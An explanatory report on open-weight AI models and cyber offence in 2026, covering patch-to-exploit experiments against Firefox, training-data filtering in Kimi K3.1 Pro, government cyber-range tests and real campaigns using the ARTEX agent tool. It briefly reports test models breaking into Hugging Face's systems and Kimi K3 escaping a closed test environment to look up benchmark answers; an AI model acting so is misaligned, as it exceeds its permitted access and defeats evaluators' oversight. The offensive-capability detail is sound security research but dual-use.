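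OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took the opposite view on 17 August. In a post that linked to the GLM-5.3 launch page, he warned that open-weight models with cyber skills at or near the level of the best models would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape" (quoted in *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*). The later tests partly support this. GLM-5.3 can build exploits and rarely refuses, and nobody can withdraw it. But it was close to the best models only on CyberGym, and it scored 22 points below OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitBench.

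The Hugging Face incident, a few weeks before the warning, also complicates OpenAI's position. Closed models that OpenAI was running in a test broke into Hugging Face's systems. Vetting customers would not have prevented the intrusion, and Hugging Face used an open-weight model to investigate it.

Each company was defending the arrangement that suits its business. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed models, including restricted versions for approved defenders, and a free model that is nearly as good threatens those sales. Z.ai sells access to GLM-5.3 for $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens, and the free download advertises that service. Headlines about GLM-5.3 matching Mythos also help Z.ai raise money. The company listed its shares in Hong Kong in January at a market value of $7 billion and also plans to list in Shanghai, according to CAISI.

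Z.ai and Anthropic both benefit, though, if people think GLM-5.3 is nearly as skilled as Mythos: Z.ai because it makes the model, and Anthropic because a dangerous open-weight rival strengthens its argument for restrictions. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence of the model's skill than it looks. CAISI's assessment is stronger evidence because CAISI has no model to sell, although it belongs to a government that competes with China over AI.

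### What a two-week delay can achieve

Delaying the release of a model's weights is a temporary form of vetted access. Until the release, defenders chosen by the developer can use the model to search for flaws, while everyone else has to use it through a supervised service or wait. The developer can also keep improving the safeguards during that time.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* overstates the difference when it contrasts Z.ai's temporary measure with a permanent one at OpenAI and Anthropic, since Anthropic also wanted only a head start for defenders. The main differences were how long the head start lasted and what came after it. Anthropic's partners had Mythos Preview for two months before the public got Fable 5, a model of similar skill with filters that Anthropic can still adjust. Z.ai's partners had about two weeks before anyone could download GLM-5.3 and run it without filters.

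Two weeks is much less time than it takes to repair software. More than six weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic knew of fixes for only about 6 per cent of the open-source flaws it had reported. Z.ai still had 2,383 flaws under embargo ten days or less before it published the weights, so maintainers had probably not fixed most of them by the release. Attackers could then use the same model to search the same projects.

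Waiting until maintainers had fixed the serious flaws on Z.ai's ledger would have taken many months, judging by Anthropic's figures, and a rival might have published a similar model in the meantime. Moonshot published the weights of the more capable Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. A long delay by one company therefore protects software only until another company releases the weights of a similar model.

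A short delay can still be useful if outsiders test the model during the delay. CAISI published its assessment about three weeks after the weights came out, and Anthropic reported the safeguard failures about a month after. By then Z.ai could improve the filters on its own service, but it could not change the copies people had already downloaded.

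## Turning published Firefox fixes into exploits

Anyone who downloaded GLM-5.3 after August 2026 could use it to search for unknown flaws. They could also use it to study the fixes that defenders published every week, since a fix shows where a flaw is. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had used such fixes to build working attacks on six successive Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each.

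### Why a fix gives away the flaw

In the library program from the first section, the fix is one new line that rejects names longer than 32 characters. Anyone who compares the two versions can see that line and infer the flaw in the old one without searching the program for it. Every desk that still runs the old version is then at risk.

The patch gap is the wait before a published fix reaches users. In an open-source project such as Firefox, it begins before the release, because developers add the fix to the public source code and users get it only when a later version comes out. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic, found a median wait of 19 days for 18 Firefox fixes. (An N-day is a vulnerability that is already public but that some users have not yet patched.) Microsoft usually publishes a Windows fix and the update on the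 same day, so the gap is the time people take to install it. One of Microsoft's update services typically takes seven days to offer a fix to 90 per cent of an organisation's devices, and it forces a restart only on day 11.

Mozilla tries to make its fixes less conspicuous. It describes them in the source code as ordinary improvements, according to the German trade article *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (KIberblick, 2026). It also restricts access to the bug reports until most users have updated (Braun and Kerschbaumer, *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, 2026). An attacker therefore has to work out which changes fix vulnerabilities, but can still read all of them.

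Turning a published fix into an exploit used to be slow work for specialists. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft's fix. In 2020, the security company Mandiant studied 25 flaws that attackers exploited after a fix was released, and 16 had taken a month or more to exploit. In March 2026, Claude, with human guidance, produced a working FreeBSD exploit for Calif three days after the advisory.

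### Epoch AI's experiment

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) examines whether an unsophisticated attacker with little money could exploit the patch gap using a model anyone can download. It tests every Firefox version that was current between 17 September and 26 October, from 156.0 to 158.0.1. For each version, GLM-5.3 could use only information that was public on the day of release.

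It succeeded against all six. A Firefox user only had to open a web page for the attacker to read a file on their computer. The same access would have exposed saved passwords and the cookies that keep the user logged in to websites, so an attacker could have impersonated the user on some of those sites.

GLM-5.3 had up to 48 hours per attempt, and its fastest success took about 12. These Firefox versions were current for just under seven days on average. An attacker who started on release day and needed the full 48 hours would have had four or five days before the next version came out, and longer against people who were slow to update.

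The $1,000 covers the computing for a successful attack on one version. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment. An attacker might not need such an environment but would probably have to pay for some trial and error.

Six out of six is also a count of releases, not attempts, so it doesn't show how often a single run succeeds. The six were not fully independent tests either, because they were three main versions and a small update to each, and all the attacks on the most recent releases needed the same extra flaw, for which Mozilla had published no fix. Without this zero-day, GLM-5.3 had some control over the browser but could not reach the user's files. According to KIberblick, the model rediscovered the flaw by itself in every attempt. The experiment therefore tested more than the ability to read fixes, and some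 of the attacks might have failed if Mozilla had already repaired the flaw.

Epoch AI reported the zero-day to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October. The full report came out two days later, while anyone who had not updated was still vulnerable. Ament and colleagues expect the fix to make similar attacks harder but have not established that 159.0 is safe from such attacks.

They also spent around $100,000 trying to attack Google's Chrome and failed. They warn that this is not strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since a stronger open-weight model or better instructions might work. But the failure does show that the $1,000 price applies to attacks on those Firefox versions, not to attacks on browsers in general.

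No provider's safeguards interrupted the work, not even those on Z.ai's own service, which was supposed to screen risky requests. So an attacker might not have needed a computer large enough to run the model.

### Anthropic's study with Mythos Preview

Anthropic had published its own study of the problem on 8 June. Xiao and colleagues tested models on 18 fixes for Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs the code of web pages, and on 21 fixes for the Windows kernel. They turned off the safeguards on the public models, including Claude Opus 4.8.

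| What the model achieved | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Crashed the unfixed Firefox engine | 14 of 18 | 11 of 18 |
| Built a working Firefox exploit | 8 of 18 | 2 of 18 |
| Crashed the unfixed version of Windows | 18 of 21 | 15 of 21 |
| Took full control of Windows | 8 of 21 | 0 of 21 |

Opus 4.8 was almost as good as Mythos Preview at working out what a fix repaired and triggering the flaw, but much worse at turning a crash into an exploit. Mythos Preview also triggered crashes more consistently. When each model had 50 attempts at crashing the Firefox engine through each flaw, Mythos Preview succeeded every time on seven flaws, while Opus 4.8 did so on one.

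Mythos Preview finished its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour, 18 days before users could get the version that contained the fix. It finished all eight Firefox exploits in about 12 hours. The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700, about $2,000 each. Each combined several steps to give an ordinary user complete control of the machine.

The Windows results also cast doubt on the common practice of using exploitability ratings to decide which updates can wait. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, but Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and built a full exploit for one in the "unlikely" group. Microsoft based its ratings on what human researchers could do, so an organisation that postpones updates because of them may be taking a larger risk than it thinks.

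Eight out of 18 looks much worse than six out of six, but the two studies asked different questions. Anthropic asked whether a model could exploit one particular fix. Epoch AI asked whether a model could find any way to attack a particular release, and a release gives an attacker many fixes to choose from. Firefox 159 alone contained 167 security patches, according to Arghire (2026), in *Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*. Suppose a model had only a 2 per cent chance of exploiting each of them, and that the chances were independent. The probability of at least one success would be

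1 − 0.98^167 ≈ 0.97

A model that nearly always fails on a given fix could therefore still succeed against nearly every release.

The targets also differed. Anthropic tested the JavaScript engine by itself, whereas GLM-5.3 had to get past the whole browser's defences. But GLM-5.3 could use any other flaw it found, while Mythos Preview got credit only for exploiting the flaw it was given. The Windows flaws are useful only to someone who can already run programs on the machine, while the Firefox attack works on a stranger who visits a web page. The time limits and budgets were different too. Finding out which model is better at this would require running both on the same releases with the same budget.

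### What this does to a defender's head start

By late September, attackers could use models comparable to Mythos Preview, as Fasano and colleagues acknowledged. From then on, anyone with a capable open-weight model could try to turn each published fix into an exploit against users who hadn't yet updated.

An attacker may need a model as good as the defender's to find a well-hidden flaw from scratch, but once the fix is public, a weaker model may be enough to exploit the flaw. *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news article about Mozilla's plans, reports that the company has seen signs of this. GLM-5.3 appears able to use some fixes to exploit flaws that stronger models had found.

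Defenders with better models publish more fixes, which give attackers more leads. Mozilla has used the strongest models from Anthropic and OpenAI since February, and has since released more than seven times as many security fixes as in the same period of 2025. It believes this early access let it remove many deep flaws before attackers had comparable tools. That is plausible for fixes that users had installed by late August, because GLM-5.3 came too late to be used to exploit those flaws on their machines.

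Many other projects will publish their fixes later, since most of the flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers still had no known fix in November. By then, attackers will already have GLM-5.3 or something better, so users will have to update quickly to benefit from the head start.

Firefox is close to the best case for defenders, since it downloads updates automatically and needs only a restart. Router firmware and phone operating systems often take weeks or months to update, and KIberblick reports that Epoch AI is particularly worried about them. Hospitals and factories may have to wait for scheduled maintenance to update medical devices or industrial control systems. If such a device shares a component with software that is updated sooner, publishing the fix for that software may put the device at greater risk for months.

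An unfixed flaw stays available to anyone who finds it, so these results don't show that defenders would be better off leaving flaws unfixed. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open-weight models favour attackers or defenders overall. Attackers do not need to build everything themselves, however. *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reports that in November Google uncovered an AI framework designed to turn patches into exploits.

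### Remedies and their costs

The most obvious remedy is to release fixes faster. Firefox moved to a faster schedule in September and now ships updates weekly, as Chrome does. Mozilla's Sylvestre Ledru had called the change an "experiment", according to TechSpot's *Firefox is switching to a faster release schedule, just like Chrome* (2026). The six versions that GLM-5.3 attacked came out roughly weekly, so weekly updates are not enough by themselves. Mozilla also can't keep shortening the interval. Bobby Holley, a Mozilla engineer whose explanation Antipov summarises, points out that a new browser version needs several days of testing and that users don't always install it promptly. With less testing, more updates would break something, and users who have had a bad update may put off the next one.

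Another remedy is to publish fixes later. Mozilla has gone back to withholding its regression tests until the fix reaches users. These tests check that an old flaw has not returned, so they can show an attacker how to trigger it. But Xiao and colleagues found that Mythos Preview built eight Firefox exploits without the tests, so withholding them probably offers little protection against a model that strong.

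Keeping the fix itself private until release, as Epoch AI recommends, would help more. It would also make Firefox less open, because volunteers couldn't review the fix beforehand, and other projects that use Firefox's code might get it later. After release, attackers could still look for the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of the finished program, which is how Mythos Preview worked out the Windows flaws. Epoch AI has not tested whether open-weight models can do this too, but it expects the threat to grow as they improve.

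Xiao and colleagues would prefer to reduce the number of flaws that need fixing. They suggest rewriting critical components in languages such as Rust, which prevent most memory errors, and adding defences that block whole classes of exploit. This would help even where updates are slow, as long as the device eventually gets the new code. But rewriting large amounts of working software takes a long time, so it can't do much about the flaws that maintainers are fixing now.

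Mozilla's own new plan is to release fixes for different layers of Firefox at different times. An attacker normally needs at least two flaws to take over the browser, one to run code inside the part that displays the page and another to escape from the sandbox around it. Staggering the fixes for these layers is meant to prevent the published fixes from revealing both halves of an attack at once. This requires coordinating several development processes and might delay some finished fixes, although Mozilla says it does not want to slow repairs down. It has not announced a start date.

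Epoch AI's experiment exposes a weakness in this plan. In the attacks on the most recent versions, GLM-5.3 got one flaw from a published fix and found the other itself. Mozilla hopes to make the other flaw an attacker needs hard to find by searching its code with the strongest models first, so staggering will work best if defenders keep having better models than attackers.

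## Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro: removing attack material from training

Most safeguards do little once a developer has published a model's weights, as with GLM-5.3. In October 2026, Moonshot tried one that might last longer, removing material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data before publishing the weights, so that the model would have less skill to misuse. On Moonshot's own test of exploit-building, this lowered the score from 90.5 to 81 per cent, still well above the previous model, Kimi K3, which had scored 33 per cent.

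### Kimi K3 against the leading American models

Moonshot released K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI tested the model together, and CAISI (2026) posted the results on 23 July. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the exact ExploitBench scores.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
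| ExploitBench, overall score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| ExploitBench, full exploits | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| The Last Ones, average step reached out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

K3 overtook GLM-5.2, which had been the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks in June. Its lead on ExploitBench was modest, given that scores can move by a few points between assessments (CAISI had reported 21.4 per cent for GLM-5.2 two weeks earlier). The American models were far ahead of K3. They completed exploits for about half of the flaws, while K3 completed none. K3 was still useful for vulnerability research, and later found 15 flaws in Windows in the study by Kim and colleagues.

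K3 also finished The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, in one of ten attempts. Four publicly available closed models had already done so, the best of them in six or seven attempts out of ten. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent.

K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or network attacks. As in CAISI's earlier tests, the American models ran with their system-level safeguards off.

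Some critics objected that a token limit had held K3's score down. Each attempt on The Last Ones ended after 100 million tokens, and K3 tends to use a lot of them. The critics added that the count rose quickly because it included text the model was rereading. K3 probably would have got further with a higher limit, since AISI had found that results on its ranges kept improving with more computing power. But the closed models would have improved too, so the limit may not explain much of the gap. Because the limit applied to the network attack, it also does little to explain why K3 completed no exploits.

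The limit matters less to an attacker, who can simply try again. If each attempt has a one in ten chance of success and the attempts are independent, ten attempts give

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65

or about a 65 per cent chance of at least one success. On a real network, though, the failed attempts might alert the defenders, which could not happen on The Last Ones.

The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why K3 was so much weaker at cyber tasks than at general ones. Michael Kratsios, a US science adviser, had accused Moonshot of training K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced requests about attacks, so a model trained on Fable's answers would learn a lot about programming but little about exploits. If this is right, the classifiers also slowed the spread of cyber skills to open-weight models. But Fable 5 had been available for only about 18 days when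 K3 came out, leaving little time to collect answers and train on them.

### The data Moonshot removed

K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more post-training. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws as that training increased. Moonshot traced the improvement to security-related text in the general data used midway through training and to security exercises among the tasks the model practised by trial and error. Moonshot removed both from the version it planned to publish but kept the general programming tasks.

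It then compared that version with one trained with the attack material left in. The test used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel and Node.js, a program that runs JavaScript on servers, with the software's defences switched on. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the target run code the model had chosen. This is a demanding test of building exploits, but because the model was given a hint, it doesn't show whether the model could find the flaws unaided.

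*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives Moonshot's scores for K3 and for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a rival open-weight model. The last column converts the percentages into numbers of tasks, assuming a test of 21 tasks, the smallest number that fits all of Moonshot's figures.

| Model | Tasks solved | If the test had 21 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% | 19 |
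| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |

If the test had 21 tasks, the model solved two fewer after the removal. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much about half the time, so the test can't establish that the removal had any effect. The percentages would also fit 42 or 63 tasks, but even then the difference could be luck.

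The three attempts may also hide part of the effect, because a model that becomes less reliable can still succeed on its second or third try. Suppose that all the tasks are equally hard and that a model solves one with probability p on each attempt. The share it solves within three attempts is then

1 − (1 − p)^3

A score of 90.5 per cent corresponds to p of about 54 per cent, and a score of 81 per cent to about 43 per cent. On that assumption, removing the attack material made a single attempt about a fifth less likely to succeed. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so this estimate is rough.

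Either way, removing the attack material offset only a small part of the gain from the extra training. K3.1 Pro gained 48 points over K3, and would have gained 57 without the removal.

Constantin notes that K3 escaped from a closed test environment in August to look up a benchmark's answers online. Information about recently disclosed flaws is also online, so if the model could reach the internet during Moonshot's test, all the scores might be too high.

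### Why general programming skill limits the effect

Anyone who removes a model's trained refusals can use the skills the model already had. Filtering the training data is meant to keep the model from learning those skills. If it works, every downloaded copy lacks them, so filtering is one of the few safeguards that might still work after a model's weights are published.

However, removing attack material does not remove everything an attacker needs. To fix the flaw in the library program from the first section, a programmer has to understand that a long name overwrites neighbouring memory, and writing an exploit starts with the same understanding. The rest of the exploit takes patience, careful debugging and knowledge of how programs use memory, all of which a model can learn from ordinary programming. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview's skill also came from general improvements. A developer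 could remove ordinary programming material too, but the model would then be much worse at the work most customers want it for.

Moonshot AI also started removing attack material late. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of K3, whose weights the company had planned to publish in July. Leaving attack material out of post-training could not erase what K3 had already learned. A company that filtered its data from the beginning might achieve more, but it would have to decide what to remove before it knew how capable the model would become.

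Research on filtering other kinds of dangerous knowledge out of training data suggests that a model can still learn some of it through further training, although filtering can make this slower and more expensive.

Filtering also weakens the model for defenders, such as a security team that wants to confirm a flaw by building an exploit. The developer of a closed model can relax the safeguards for approved users, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Moonshot could do something similar only by offering the unfiltered version separately.

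Moonshot argues that publishing K3.1 Pro adds little risk beyond that of models already available. Maier reports that the company does not want open-weight models to exceed what existing models can do in cybersecurity, and that it considers K3.1 Pro weaker than closed models that have been publicly available for at least three months. Moonshot also argues that cybersecurity capabilities should spread gradually, and that downloadable models help defenders, for example by letting them check old code that nobody has reviewed for years.

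The public can use the closed models only with their safeguards on, so publishing an equally skilled model without effective safeguards still gives attackers something new. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is a better comparison than the closed models because it is also open-weight. On Moonshot's test, it did slightly better than the released K3.1 Pro and slightly worse than the unfiltered version. If those small differences are real, the filtering kept K3.1 Pro from becoming the best freely available model on that test.

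### K3.1 Pro against Mythos 5

In December, AISI compared K3.1 Pro with Anthropic's Mythos 5 on three new cyber ranges and called K3.1 Pro the first open-weight model to reach Mythos 5's level. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes the tests in detail. Both models used the same set-up, with no internet access and up to 200 million tokens per attempt, twice the limit K3 had in July. AISI switched off Mythos 5's safeguards but ran K3.1 Pro as released, through an online service.

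The first range, Doing Life, is a small company network with basic protections that many real companies lack. Every machine runs antivirus software, weaker login methods are disabled, and the machines sign their messages to one another so that an intruder can't easily forge them. The model starts inside the network and has to complete 23 steps. In the second range, Doing Life Advanced, the model starts outside with no password, and its only way in is a vulnerable website that AISI deliberately exposed. The machines also have the latest fixes, and user accounts have fewer privileges. The third range, Zero Energy, has no planted way in.

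| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life, completed attacks | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Doing Life, average step reached out of 23 | 20 | 19 |
| Doing Life Advanced, completed attacks | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Zero Energy, completed attacks | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

There were too few attempts for K3.1 Pro's small lead to be meaningful. Two successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate of anything from about 3 to 56 per cent, so either model could be considerably better than the other without these tests showing it. The average number of steps completed is better evidence that the models are close, because it also counts progress in failed attempts.

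K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and AISI did not have to modify the model or bypass its safeguards. The data removal is therefore its main protection against misuse for such attacks, but the model still reached at least the level of one that Anthropic had restricted to vetted users in June. AISI did not compare the released model with the unfiltered one, so the removal may have weakened it to some degree.

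A successful run by K3.1 Pro cost about $42. If the failed runs cost the same, an attacker would pay around $140 per success on Doing Life and $420 on the advanced version. Both are much less than a skilled person would charge for the work.

Like AISI's earlier ranges, these had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. They also had no cloud services, which many companies now rely on.

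### The range that only GPT-6 models solved

Zero Energy is AISI's hardest range. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), AISI spent five months building it with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. A security review found no known way to break in, so an attacker has to discover a route that the designers missed.

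OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

| Model | Completed attacks | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 finished runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took GPT-6.2 Astra 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to "hold for a lot longer".

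OpenAI's models had their cyber safeguards switched off in this test, so the public versions might not achieve the same result. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also reports that no security team was watching the network and that a mistake in the set-up gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The mistake makes it harder to tell how well the intended defences would have held.

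AISI concluded that neither K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 can break into a well-secured network with no known weaknesses. Twelve failures don't quite prove that, since a model that succeeds in 10% of runs would fail twelve in a row more than a quarter of the time. But they show that both models are far behind GPT-6 Astra on this range. When Moonshot published weights that matched a leading closed model from June, OpenAI already had a much stronger one. According to Faisal, AISI expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models during 2027.

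The difference in skill between GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed completely, and GPT-6 Astra, which succeeded completely, may be smaller than those results make it look. A network attack takes many steps, and failing one can end it, so a moderate improvement in reliability can turn a model that rarely finishes into one that usually does. If an attack has 20 steps, a model that gets each one right 90 per cent of the time completes the whole attack in about 12 per cent of its attempts, while a model that gets each one right 99 per cent of the time completes it in about 82 per cent.

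### Network attacks and vulnerability research

An intruder can get through many networks without discovering a new software flaw. They may find a password in a file, use an account with too many privileges, or exploit a known flaw on a machine that nobody has updated. A range like Doing Life, where AISI planted the route, mainly tests whether a model can recognise and combine such openings. Success on it doesn't show whether the model can find a zero-day in FreeBSD or build an exploit for Firefox. AISI did not test exploit development in its December comparison, so K3.1 Pro may be well behind Mythos 5 at the work that first led Anthropic to restrict its models.

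Zero Energy is closer to research because the models had to find a route that nobody had planted, but success there does not mean a model can find flaws in any software it is given. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested the skills separately. On FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of the hard challenges, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top group, Elite. On Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra had succeeded on every attempt and GPT-5.6 Sol on none.

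Exploit-building scores show a similar difference. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reported that the model scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench but only 39.0 per cent on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. It scored 42.4 per cent on ExploitGym. The newer flaws may be harder, or the model may have learned about the older ones in training. Either way, the original ExploitBench, on which K3 trailed badly in July, can no longer measure progress among the best closed models.

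K3.1 Pro's 81 per cent on Moonshot's test, which also used recent flaws, is not directly comparable with GPT-6 Astra's score, because the two companies chose different flaws and Moonshot gave its model a hint and three attempts at each. To find out how much exploit-building skill the filtered model retained, independent testers would have to run it, Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra on the same new flaws.

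## What is known of attackers' use of open-weight models

Attackers used open-weight models in several large hacking campaigns in autumn 2026, mostly for simpler work than building browser exploits. In the cases investigators have described in detail, attackers used the models to look for familiar kinds of weakness in many organisations at once. None of these accounts describes an attacker using an open-weight model to find a zero-day in widely used software.

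### What governments reported

On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. In the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), three officials explained that attackers were misusing automated tools that security teams had built to test their own systems. Johnson's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that the attackers combined these tools with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Such resellers sell access to a model without its developer's permission, so the phrase covers closed models as well as open-weight ones. It doesn't indicate which kind the attackers used more often.

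The officials wrote that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", as Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The tools made attacks faster, cheaper, more persistent and more thorough. Good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the NCSC had seen. The attacks were noisy and so easy to detect, but the officials warned that this could change if someone builds a stealthier tool.

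A week later, the NCSC published a post with a more alarming title, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). It does not contradict the earlier post, which was about what attackers had done, because it is about the progress of the strongest models.

The rise in attacks was not apparent at first. On 22 September, software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks, according to Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026). On 3 November, experts still had not seen a rise in exploitation to match the number of flaws being found. Three weeks later, the NCSC dated the rise in attacks to September. The NCSC may have learned of many incidents weeks after they happened, or attacks may have risen much less than fixes. If reports do arrive that late, seeing few reported attacks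 in the first month after a model's release is weak evidence that nobody is misusing it.

One of the few published counts comes from Japan, where the privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is about 52 a day, at least seven times the spring rate. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but this can't be confirmed from the count. There may also have been fewer attacks than reports, since one break-in at a shared supplier can lead many of its customers to file reports.

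On 5 December, the FBI warned that attackers had been running AI-enabled campaigns against critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, with government and law enforcement among the targets. The FBI calls the campaigns "SI-enabled" because an executive order requires agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). The term does not imply that the attackers had unusually powerful models.

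The FBI did not name any victims or say how many incidents there had been. Earlier that week, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, a different body from CAISI, which tests models) said it had responded to "numerous" incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments and infrastructure operators. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) notes that CISA did not distinguish attempts from successful break-ins. CISA agreed with the NCSC that attackers were using the same techniques as before, but faster and against more organisations at once.

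### Attacks in which investigators identified the model

Much of the FBI's warning concerns ARTEX, an open-source tool released in July 2026 for authorised security tests. It is a harness that can run whichever language model its user chooses. GitHub, which hosted it, removed it on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies kept spreading. One count found 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet between June and late November, and about 90 per cent first appeared after the removal. Some belong to researchers and legitimate testers.

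Seven South Korean financial institutions disclosed breaches between late September and early October, and investigators linked the attacks to ARTEX. *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models* (Vehent, 2026), citing Korean news coverage, reports that the attackers mainly used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6 in supporting roles.

The attackers got in through services that returned customers' records without checking whether the person asking was allowed to see them. Semgrep had tested GLM-5.2 on this type of flaw in June, so attackers have probably used at least one skill from the tests in real attacks. Vehent stresses that the attackers needed no zero-day exploits and that security testers have been reporting such flaws for twenty years. But the banks presumably did not know about the flaws in their own services, and the attackers still had to find them.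 This is vulnerability research, though much easier than finding a new flaw in an operating system.

In a second campaign, a group linked to China targeted more than 200 organisations. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) reports that the group used ARTEX with DeepSeek and another commercial model against targets including foreign ministries, telecommunications providers and American defence and semiconductor organisations. The attackers planted malicious software at nine of the targets, under 5 per cent of the total. However, CrowdStrike found extensive intrusions at the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026). Neither CrowdStrike nor the press report that Bot Mutiny summarises cited confirmation from a government or victim.

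A person directed the agents throughout. *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) reports that planning alone used about 1.4 billion input tokens in one intrusion. That many tokens would cost about $17 at the price AISI calculated for DeepSeek V4 Pro in July, and about $1,200 with Claude Opus 4.6. The $17 figure is only a rough guide, because the attackers may have used a different version of DeepSeek or done some of the planning with the other model. It does show why the NCSC put so much emphasis on cost, since an attacker who spends that little per target can afford to fail at most of them.

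Some attackers gave their models very little guidance. Eric Loui, an analyst at CrowdStrike, described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which the attacker named the target and asked the model to find a way in. The model found and exploited a flaw in about 90 minutes. According to Johnson, Loui said that attackers often use older models because the safeguards on those models are easy to overcome.

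The models used in these attacks may have been able to do more. Vehent calls them mid-tier, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did slightly better than the released Kimi K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's exploit-building test. The attackers could get in without harder exploits, which is the most likely reason they did not attempt them.

It is also unclear how much the attackers relied on the weights being public. If the group that targeted the ministries used DeepSeek's own online service instead of downloading the model, DeepSeek could have seen the group's requests and closed its account. The published accounts establish which company made the main model, but not where the attackers ran it.

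### "Black October"

In late October, maintainers and researchers disclosed so many critical flaws that commentators began speaking of "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, names two of the disclosures, PHP2Shell (PHP is a programming language that many websites use) and one in GitLab, a platform for storing and sharing code.

A disclosure means that somebody has found a flaw, but the flaw may not lead to an attack. On 23 October, for example, CrowdStrike judged that obstacles to building a usable attack from PHP2Shell would probably prevent immediate, widespread exploitation. Telling whether AI was helping attackers or defenders that month requires separate counts of the flaws defenders found, the flaws attackers found, and breaches.

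Defenders found more flaws. Linux kernel developers fixed more than a thousand in a single month, and big technology companies fixed hundreds in single updates, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). This is mostly good news, despite the risk of attacks before patches are installed.

Nobody has a good count of the flaws attackers have found, because attackers don't publish them. Defenders learn of one only when they catch somebody using it or find the same flaw themselves.

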